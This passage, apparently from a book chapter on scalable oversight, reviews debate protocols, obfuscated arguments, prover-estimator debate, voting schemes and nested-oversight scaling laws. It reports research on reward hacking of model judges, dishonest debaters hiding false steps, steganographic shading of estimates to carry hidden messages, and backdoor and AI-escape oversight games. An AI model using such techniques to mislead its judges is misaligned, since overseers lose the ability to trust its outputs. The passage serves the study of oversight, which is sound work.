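Training a model to win debates will make it more persuasive, which could be dangerous. To test this, Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters of different strengths in a tournament. Debaters at every level were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and being right helped stronger debaters more. So when a debater faced a copy of itself, judges were more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because persuasiveness helped them most when they defended wrong answers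 and the judge heard no reply. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, being right was again an advantage, but the advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

These results are about equal opponents. If the debaters have Elo ratings E₁ and E₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Suppose, for illustration, that being right helps a debater as much as 100 extra points of skill. Between equally skilled debaters, the honest one then wins 64% of the time. If the dishonest debater is 200 points more skilled, the honest one wins only 36% of the time, and the judge does worse than chance. The obvious way to keep skill equal is to use two copies of the same model. Even then, the sides may be uneven, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. This helps when the model's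 beliefs are true, but when they are false, it adds to the problem of the blind spots that both copies share.

Model judges are easy to sway. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), rhetorical style could lead five openly available models to prefer a false answer after one round. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about Covid and the climate. A consultant who was right helped model judges more than a debate did, but one who was wrong did much more damage.

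That difference matters for training, where the judge's verdict becomes a reward. Kenton and colleagues also tested what happened when the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, weak judges were about as likely to be convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes. In debate, they were much better at noticing wrong answers, although they also rejected somewhat more right ones.

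The same laboratory, Google DeepMind, later ran the training itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. When the model was rewarded only for convincing the judge, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, earning more reward the less the judge believed the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters on tasks where nobody can measure accuracy to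 decide when to stop.

This worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Khan and colleagues had seen the same preference for length in GPT-4-Turbo, so they imposed word limits too.

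Other remedies change who judges or how the models argue. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several people's votes and giving some more weight than others, but no kind of panel significantly helped model judges. In panels of similar judges who discussed the case, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two models work together to resolve their disagreement. Weak model judges did better with this than with debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But cooperation is less reassuring if the overseer suspects that both models are inclined to withhold information from her.

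A limit of 150 words stops a critic from overwhelming the judge with text, but it also leaves an honest critic unable to explain a mistake that needs 300 words.

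## When no one can find the false step

Even with plenty of room to explain a mistake, an honest critic must first find it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument so that no one knows where the mistake is. They had people who knew physics debate physics problems, with online workers who didn't know physics as judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

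At first, dishonest debaters could avoid giving precise answers, or use an ambiguous word and later pick whichever meaning suited them. New rules dealt with both tricks. One, *cross-examination*, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which hasn't seen the later arguments. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part played the copy. But Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stops an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

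### An argument with 1,000 steps

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 1,000 steps that together imply it. Exactly one step is false, and neither she nor Bob has any idea which. Each step is then 99.9% likely to be true, and Bob has to admit this whichever step the judge asks about. But the chance that all 1,000 are true is zero.

The same confidence in each step can go with very different chances that the whole argument is sound, depending on how the possible errors are related:

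| Possible errors | Chance that all 1,000 steps are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false | 0% |
| Each step has a separate 0.1% chance of being false | 37% |
| Either every step is true or every step is false | 99.9% |

A judge who looks at steps one at a time can't tell whether the argument is sound or contains a false step. Random sampling doesn't help much. If she checks 50 of 1,000 steps, she has a 5% chance of finding a single false one. If she started with even odds that the argument had a false step, she should still put the chance at 49% after finding 50 sound steps. She would need to check 900 steps for a 90% chance of finding the error. Bisection also fails, because at each stage Bob has to guess which half contains the error.

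Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can judge better than chance. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. The second claim is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Bob knows that exactly one is false, but he can't say which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

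The physics debaters used a looser version of this method. They chose a relevant subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong, then argued that it supported the answer. After enough repetitions, a debater either is defending something true or has collected several false claims that he is allowed to assume, which makes the wrong answer easy to defend.

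### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge who distrusts long arguments in which the critic can't find a mistake may also distrust honest ones, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors, because a fast mathematical test shows this without finding them, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. The dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong but that he can't say which.

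Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Some honest arguments already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. On the final claims, the two sides might disagree only about whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

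The model trained on two million supplier histories could face the same difficulty. Suppose Bob correctly predicts that a supplier will cancel, because its record resembles those of many suppliers that did. Alice lists 1,000 reasons why suppliers cancel and claims that none applies. Bob has good grounds to reject her conclusion, but he can't tell from them which of her 1,000 claims is false. He could argue that her whole approach is unreliable, but his reason would be a pattern in the histories that the judge can't check in a debate.

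Barnes and Christiano constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. However, they didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments don't show how often the strategy would succeed. Amplification has a related problem. A tree of questions may include some that no copy can answer, and the overseer may not notice without unpacking the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for someone to find any error, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

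### What debate could do with unlimited debaters

Complexity theory had suggested that debate could do much more. The original proof by Irving and colleagues covered problems in the class PSPACE. Adding cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are astronomically long.

The judge hardly has to read anything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits of a debate she must look at. In one procedure, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and the two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most

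log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For a computation with 1,048,576 steps, the overseer needs to see 23 bits, fewer than the 27 that Christiano felt fairly safe showing to a low-bandwidth overseer. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

These results guarantee that a person can settle questions about enormous objects after reading almost nothing, but they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If Bob can find any error, however much computation it takes, obfuscated arguments can't arise. A real Bob can't factor RSA-2048, and the theorems don't account for the computation he would need. Barnes and Christiano calculate that if the debaters are limited to fast algorithms, the judge can trust essentially only conclusions in the much smaller class MA, which are those for which a debater can write out a proof that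 a fast, possibly randomized procedure can check.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from this limit. It requires that the honest side can win with little more computation than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. For a task of T steps, the honest side needs on the order of T log T operations. If the human answer to each question is fixed, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

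In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the overseer checks only that step. To support the claim that no clauses in the archive conflict, Alice would write down the subject of each passage and a verdict on each of the 245,000 comparisons within subjects. Bob would check all of this and dispute one verdict, and the overseer would read 200 words. If Bob is honest and can predict how the overseer would judge each pair, he will find any verdict she would reject.

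This protocol gives a strong guarantee about a large object, but only if the full argument exists in steps that a person could check and the debaters can write it down. The models must also be good at predicting human judgement, since they rely on their own predictions at every step and consult the human only at the disputed one. Obfuscation fails here because Bob can always find a false step. But the protocol can't help him with the supplier if his prediction comes from a pattern that he can't turn into an argument with checkable steps.

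People also disagree with each other and with themselves, so a human answer is often better described by a probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

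Small errors in such estimates can add up, so the protocol needs a condition on the reasoning as a whole. Suppose the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ. The probability of the final conclusion must then change by less than

K · δ,

for some fixed number K. If a conclusion requires 1,000 separate judgements all to come out "yes", lowering each from certain to 99.9% lowers the conclusion to 37%. A guarantee that covers even smaller changes needs a K of about 1,000. If the conclusion instead needs only a majority of the 1,000, and each has a 70% chance of a "yes", K is only a little over 4.

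The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a million steps, K would have to be far below 1,000. Even for a small, fixed K, the number of judgements can be too large to be practical, although it doesn't grow with the number of steps. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the human answer to the disputed step roughly 20 million times, because she must estimate its probability very precisely. A computer-checked version uses different constants, and a practical version would presumably accept a rougher estimate.

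The guarantee also covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that Alice can shade her estimates slightly without losing. If the right figure is 75%, she could report 74.9% or 75.1%, and a consistent choice between them can carry a message unrelated to the question. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest that Bob also check for persistent deviations over several rounds. This limits the strategy they studied, but the transcript could still contain hidden information.

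### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

Writing out every step may be impractical. A software engineer, for example, would have to document why each piece of a large program works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore a single path through a large argument, but the critic no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the *prover*, supports a claim with subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely he thinks each one is to be true.

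1. Alice answers the main question with yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger the more his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's current estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims. This lets him say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
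4. A program draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim to pursue, and moves 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how this judgement compares with Bob's last estimate.

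Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards also increase each round, so that Alice can make up for earlier losses when she finally exposes a bad estimate.

Suppose Alice organises her 1,000-step argument in three levels of ten. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. When she splits it into ten subclaims, he says exactly one is false, so each is 90% likely to be true. She picks one and splits it again. Bob now says there is a 10% chance that one of the ten parts is false, so each is 99% likely to be true. After the last split, each step is 99.9% likely to be true.

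His estimates agree from one level to the next, so Alice gains nothing on average from the comparisons between levels. If she says at the bottom that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, for an average of zero. Bob has therefore defeated the argument without knowing which step is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth well enough to benefit, and he needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers. That limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims each claim splits into. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

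The proof also doesn't provide a way to find Bob, because it builds him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the correct answers, which the overseer doesn't have. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

### True arguments that Bob can still defeat

Now suppose that all 1,000 of Alice's steps are true. Bob can again estimate 99.9% for each step and 0% for the conclusion. His estimate for each step is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, but together these estimates support the wrong answer. Alice knows that every step is true, but she earns only 0.001 when the human confirms one.

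To rule out such cases, the protocol requires *stability*. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, and the errors may be related in any way. The argument is *ρ-stable* if the answer they imply for the main claim is then wrong with a probability of at most

ρ · ε.

A conclusion that needs 1,000 true steps has ρ = 1,000, because an error rate of 0.1% per step can make it wrong every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

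Stability matters most when an argument has several levels. Suppose each claim rests on three true subclaims, any two of which are enough to establish it. Then ρ is 1.5, since at least two of the three would have to be wrong to undermine the claim. With six levels, the argument has 729 claims at the bottom, but training needs only on the order of 1.5⁶, or about 11, debates to get a useful signal. If every claim needed all three of its subclaims, training would need on the order of 3⁶, or 729, debates, and choosing a path at random would do about as well.

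An honest Alice therefore has a reason to look for overlapping evidence, such as several tests of the same piece of code. She can win against any Bob, however powerful, if she can find one stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. By the theorem about training, Alice answers almost all questions correctly when both players reach a suitable equilibrium. This result holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in any particular debate. The equilibrium also requires Bob to respond well to whatever strategy Alice has adopted, so the researchers recommend updating him several times for each update to her.

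An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others), which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

Prover-estimator debate protects the judge from obfuscated arguments by rejecting unstable arguments, whether they are true or false. This prevents the dishonest side from winning, but it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. The claim that no clauses in the archive conflict depends on all 245,000 comparisons, so Bob can defeat it even when it is true. Doubly-efficient debate suits that claim better, because Alice can write out every comparison. Prover-estimator debate seems more promising for judging whether a supplier is losing patience, if many small signs point the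 same way and a person can judge each of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division for mathematics and science. A mathematical proof usually fails if one step fails, so debaters could write proofs in a form that a computer can check and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on noisy evidence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) builds another protocol on the same stability condition. It is designed to keep the work for each question as low as that question allows.

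### Doing without the second debater

The judge may not need a second model to argue against the first if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers behind it were wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) make this assumption in *How to Avoid Debate*, and have a single model prove its result to the judge. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic.

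Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 human answers and would change only if at least 5% of them were wrong. To reverse the conclusion, a model would have to falsify at least 500 answers, and a judge who checked 60 at random would catch one about 95% of the time. Such a conclusion is also stable in the earlier sense, with ρ at most 20. The judge must also confirm that the model asked the right questions, some of which may depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues therefore have the model commit to its questions and answers by sending short checksums before the judge chooses what to check.

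This guarantees a correct result from few human judgements without assuming that any model is honest, though some versions assume that a cheating model has limited computation. It can't replace debate for every task. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for all computations that use human answers, because if a single wrong answer can change the result, the judge may have to check every answer. They argue that people should distrust results that depend on a single answer anyway, since human judgement is prone to error. That is reasonable for a review of medical studies, but a contract archive can contain exactly one damaging conflict.

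*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also uses a single model, and a program restores it to a saved state before each question. In a small experiment, the judge checks a majority verdict over many partial views of an image. The experiment shows that the procedure runs, but the judge could have estimated the majority without the model by looking at about as many views. The method would be useful for computations that process such answers further, which it didn't include.

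Experiments on prover-estimator debate have so far been discouraging. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to play both roles. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no useful information. The theorems assume that Bob responds almost as well as possible to Alice, so these results don't contradict them. But the results suggest that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such a Bob, and without him a dishonest Alice can still benefit from an argument whose false step nobody can find.

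## Keeping errors from accumulating over many steps

Most false steps in a tree of questions are ordinary slips, not obfuscated arguments. An agent misreads a clause or returns the wrong pointer, and the agents above it rely on the result. Suppose each of the 11,111 calls for the archive independently has a 0.1% chance of going wrong. A run then contains about 11 mistakes on average. If every call matters, the chance that all of them are right is

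0.999^11,111 ≈ 0.000015,

or about 0.0015%. To raise it to 90%, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about one in 105,000.

An exact count, such as the number of clauses that set a late-payment fee, depends on every call. The local question of whether any clause lets the supplier cancel is less sensitive to errors. If exactly one clause does, the tree misses it only if one of the five calls between that clause and the top goes wrong, which happens about 0.5% of the time. The overseer can catch a mistaken "yes" by following its pointer.

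### Reliability amplification

Christiano worries that amplification makes an agent less reliable as well as more capable. Suppose ten copies work on a question, each has a 1% chance of failing badly, and a single bad copy ruins the result. The group then fails about 10% of the time. A group made of ten such groups fails 63% of the time, and after a third round failure is almost certain. His remedy, *reliability amplification*, uses several copies of an agent that usually works to build one that fails much less often.

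He models an agent as well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε, so the failures he considers are worse than slips. He proposes that three copies discuss a decision, each propose an action, and all vote on which proposals they approve of. A program then picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. With ε at 1%, two or more copies are adversarial only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is adversarial 2.9% of the time, and the outcome then depends on how well the other two can tell good proposals from bad ones. If they can't, the bad proposal wins a third of the time and the overall failure rate stays at 1%. If they always can, the rate falls to 0.03%.

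Engineers protect computers from faults in a similar way, by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because a calculation has one right answer, but many decisions have several. Christiano imagines an agent that chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Voting among copies of this agent can't bring the failure rate below 1% unless the copies can agree on a good answer.

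Plans with several steps make agreement harder. Three copies might each start to reorganise the archive around a different index. Once the group adopts one copy's first step, the other two can't check or continue the work unless they understand the index that copy planned. Christiano therefore wants the copies to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The copies must also be about equally able, because a bad copy that was much cleverer than the others could steer them towards failures too subtle for them to notice. And the time they spend on discussion is time they can't spend on the question, so reliability amplification makes the system somewhat less capable. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Combining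 the two can improve both capability and reliability if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, amplification might add 10 units of capability and multiply failures by ten, while each round of voting reduces capability by 3 units. If voting divides failures by 30, one round brings them below their original level. If it divides them by only 1.5, the developer needs six rounds to do so, which remove 18 units and leave the system less capable than it was before amplification. Christiano considers the condition plausible but far from certain.

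The condition matters most when a model learns by imitating the group, because it then copies the group's failures. If the model is instead trained with the group's approval as its reward, an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward by only about 0.01, and a well-trained model should still avoid very bad actions.

### Voting until one answer leads

When a question has two possible answers, the benefit of voting is easy to calculate. Copies answer one after another, and voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead. Let e be the chance that a single vote is wrong. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The sequence with the right winner has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the wrong answer wins is therefore

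1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ).

The table shows what this means if each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| Lead required | Average votes per call | Chance that a call is wrong | Chance of any error in 11,111 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 2.04 | 0.01% | 68% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01% |

Raising the required lead by one vote divides the error rate by about 99 and adds about one vote per call. A tree 99 times as large would therefore need a lead only one vote larger to be as reliable.

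### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

Each call to OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini model produced a single move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

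After trials on random samples of moves, the researchers required a lead of three votes, so the whole run took more than three million calls. A program also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system made every move correctly. With an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what the researchers measured for short answers, a lead of two votes would have left a 65% chance of at least one error in the run, compared with about 0.1% for a lead of three.

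They estimate the cost of such a run as approximately

c · s · k / (v(2p − 1)),

where c is the price of a call, s the number of steps, k the required lead, v the share of answers that pass the filter and p the chance that such an answer is right. Because k grows only with the logarithm of s, the cost rises only slightly faster than the number of steps. Choosing the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with OpenAI's more advanced reasoning models, which weren't much more accurate on single moves.

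Giving each call more moves would have made voting much less efficient, since two answers count as the same only if every move matches. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would make 10,000 moves in a row without an error about once in 22,000 attempts.

The errors weren't completely independent, even in this simple puzzle. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors.

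One move needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 onto it. The two answers recorded the new position differently, so their votes were counted separately. If they had matched, the wrong answer would have been harder to outvote.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, a short description of the position contained everything a call needed, and each move had one right answer, so a program could compare answers exactly. Because the researchers could compute the right answer to any step, they could measure the error rate beforehand. An ordinary program of a few lines can solve the same puzzle. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the system's focus in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as "flawless execution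 of a known plan."

The archive offers few of these advantages. Lawyers may disagree about whether two clauses conflict, and someone first has to work out how to divide the question. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let the model propose ways to split a problem and vote on them. With enough votes, the system solved all the multiplications of two five-digit numbers and reached the 95% target for six-digit numbers. The system no longer relied on a fixed plan, but it was still solving problems with a single right answer.

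### When copies share a mistake

Voting removes errors that vary from copy to copy, but not errors that all copies make. Suppose copies misread 1% of the archive's 10,000 passages on average. If each passage has the same 1% risk of being misread, and voting on it continues until one reading leads by three votes, the chance of any error in the whole archive is about 1%. If all copies instead misread the same 100 passages and get the rest right, those 100 errors remain however many copies vote.

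Voting can make matters worse when most copies make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of copies overlook a right to cancel because the contract calls it a "break option". A single copy is right 40% of the time, but voting until one answer leads by three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers this to 2%. A reader raised this objection to Christiano's proposal, then noted that reliability amplification deals only with random failures and leaves the rest to security amplification.

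Most cases probably lie between complete independence and identical mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If ρ is 0.3, 15 votes are worth 2.9 independent ones and 1,000 votes are worth 3.3. With repeated samples from one model, the group settles on that model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. The paper also describes a more favourable situation, in which wrong answers differ from one another and the right one can win even if most votes are wrong.

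*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, under correlation, some error remains no matter how many models vote. In its mathematical model, a shared influence and a private one together determine whether each voter makes a mistake. If r is the share of the variation that comes from the shared influence, the error rate of a growing group approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. With e at 1% and r at 0.5, the minimum is 0.05%. That is 20 times better than a single voter, but over 11,111 calls it still means five or six errors on average.

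Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because weak models outvoted a strong one, so the agreement on wrong options is clearer evidence of shared errors. This agreement is also a warning for the archive, whose contents are much more like legal questions than like the Hanoi puzzle.

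*Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar pattern among 17 models that answer questions about images, five of which belonged to one family. Voting scored 86.7%, hardly better than the best model's 86.3%, while picking the best answer to each question would have scored 95.1%. The researchers also selected the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Voting scored 0% on these and the best model 79%, but selecting the questions this way exaggerates the contrast.

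An overseer can estimate how much the copies' errors overlap by testing them on passages whose correct answers she knows. If each copy is wrong on 1% of these passages and the errors are independent, two copies should both be wrong on about one in 10,000. If both are instead wrong on one in 200, then when one copy errs, the other has a 50% chance of erring too.

To reduce the overlap, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each vote and using different models. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of just counting them. This seems to suit the archive better, because a single copy that points to the words "break option" gives the overseer something to check, even if nine others disagree.

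### Finding the call that went wrong

Once the overseer learns of an error, she needs to find its source, which is easy if events reveal the missing detail. Suppose the tree of agents reports that no clause lets the supplier cancel, and the supplier then cancels under a clause that the company can look up. Messages never change, so the record of the run is intact. The overseer can start at that clause and follow the five calls toward the top of the tree until she finds an agent that received correct information and gave a wrong answer.

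Finding the error is harder if she knows only that the result is wrong. Suppose the tree counts 412 clauses with late-payment fees and the correct number is 415. She can't work out the correct subtotals from the correct total, so the missing clauses could be in one branch or in three.

Wei Dai, Saunders and Christiano discussed how a tree of questions could learn from experience. Neural networks learn through *backpropagation*, which works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. An error in a tree might be traced similarly, by asking at each node which subanswer was most responsible and then moving down to it. Dai objected that several subanswers might share the blame, or that the agent at the node might have caused the error by itself, as when two conflicting clauses are indexed under different subjects.

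Saunders replied that the backward pass need not take much longer than the original run if it visits each node once and does a fixed amount of work there. It could adjust everything that might have contributed to an error, and later passes could correct any excessive adjustments. He would store the instructions for each operation alongside the data so that the agents' own methods could be corrected.

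However, sentences can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way weights can. An agent that has to change at least one of ten subanswers faces 1,023 possible combinations, and trying them all at every level would quickly become impractical. Saunders hoped that agents who understood the operation could rule out most of the combinations.

In his example, a system breaks a vase because it doesn't know that vases are fragile. During the task, one agent looks for information about the vase and finds none. After the accident, the system works out that knowing vases are fragile would have changed its decision, and adds that fact to its store. The next time an agent looks, it finds the fact. The difficult step is identifying the missing fact when each agent understood only a fragment of the original decision.

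Christiano expected to add each failure to a collection of experiences, or use amplification to update a short summary of them, rather than repair trees in this way. He would then trust the process that makes decisions from that material. Saunders answered that having every agent consult the whole collection would be too slow, so the scheme depends on an efficient way to produce and use the summary. The summary could also omit a detail that matters later.

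Dai then asked about errors whose cause the overseer doesn't understand, such as those involving a linguistics concept she has never learned. Correcting these might require the system to do original science. Christiano replied that an ordinary learning system improves without doing science, and that amplification should use whatever mechanism that system uses. He accepted that this sometimes requires trial and error, but wanted to limit it because selecting trees for their results brings back the usual dangers of machine learning.

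The discussion produced no tested procedure. A practical remedy for the miscounted clauses would be to have every agent return pointers to the clauses it counted. The overseer could then compare the lists from two runs and inspect the differences, although she would still miss any clause that both runs had overlooked.

### Errors in a chain of overseers

Errors can also accumulate from one generation of AI systems to the next. In nested oversight, where each trusted system checks a stronger successor, a failure at any stage undermines every later stage. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, estimates the chance that every stage succeeds.

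The researchers had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. From the results, they gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They compared these ratings with a rough measure of the model's general ability, its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicted that skill at a game would stay flat until a model could play at all, rise in a straight line, and then flatten once the model played as well as possible. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, the paper extended the fitted lines to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer.

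| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help five villagers identify one hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would win half of the debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents did better mainly because their hidden faults worked more often, not because overseers found the faults harder to detect.

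The success rate of the chain is the product of the success rates of its stages. Adding a stage narrows the gap in ability at each stage but adds another chance to fail. The next table shows the results of the researchers' formula for a 400-point gap, assuming that one point of general ability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and the opponent. The head start is the overseer's advantage in skill over an opponent of equal general ability.

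| Overseer's head start | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If the overseer starts with no advantage, extra stages only reduce the chance of success. If the overseer does start with an advantage, a second stage helps a little, but choosing a task that favours the overseer helps far more. Engels and colleagues likewise recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from general ability than the opponent does.

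Their percentages are rough guides at best. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to, and the hidden faults in the code were often obvious to people. They ran only single-stage games and calculated results for whole chains by assuming the stages were independent. If a checker passes a blind spot on to its successor, a later stage may repeat the same mistake, much as copies of a model do when they vote.

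For a developer who had to repeat the whole process for each new system, the risk of failure would also compound across systems. If each repetition succeeded 90% of the time and a single failure meant permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control would fall below 50% after seven repetitions.

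## Building and judging a worked example

Estimates for chains of overseers come from small games and a formula. To test whether a procedure works on a real object, a developer needs an experiment in which the overseer can't read the object but someone else knows the truth about it.

### Sandwiching

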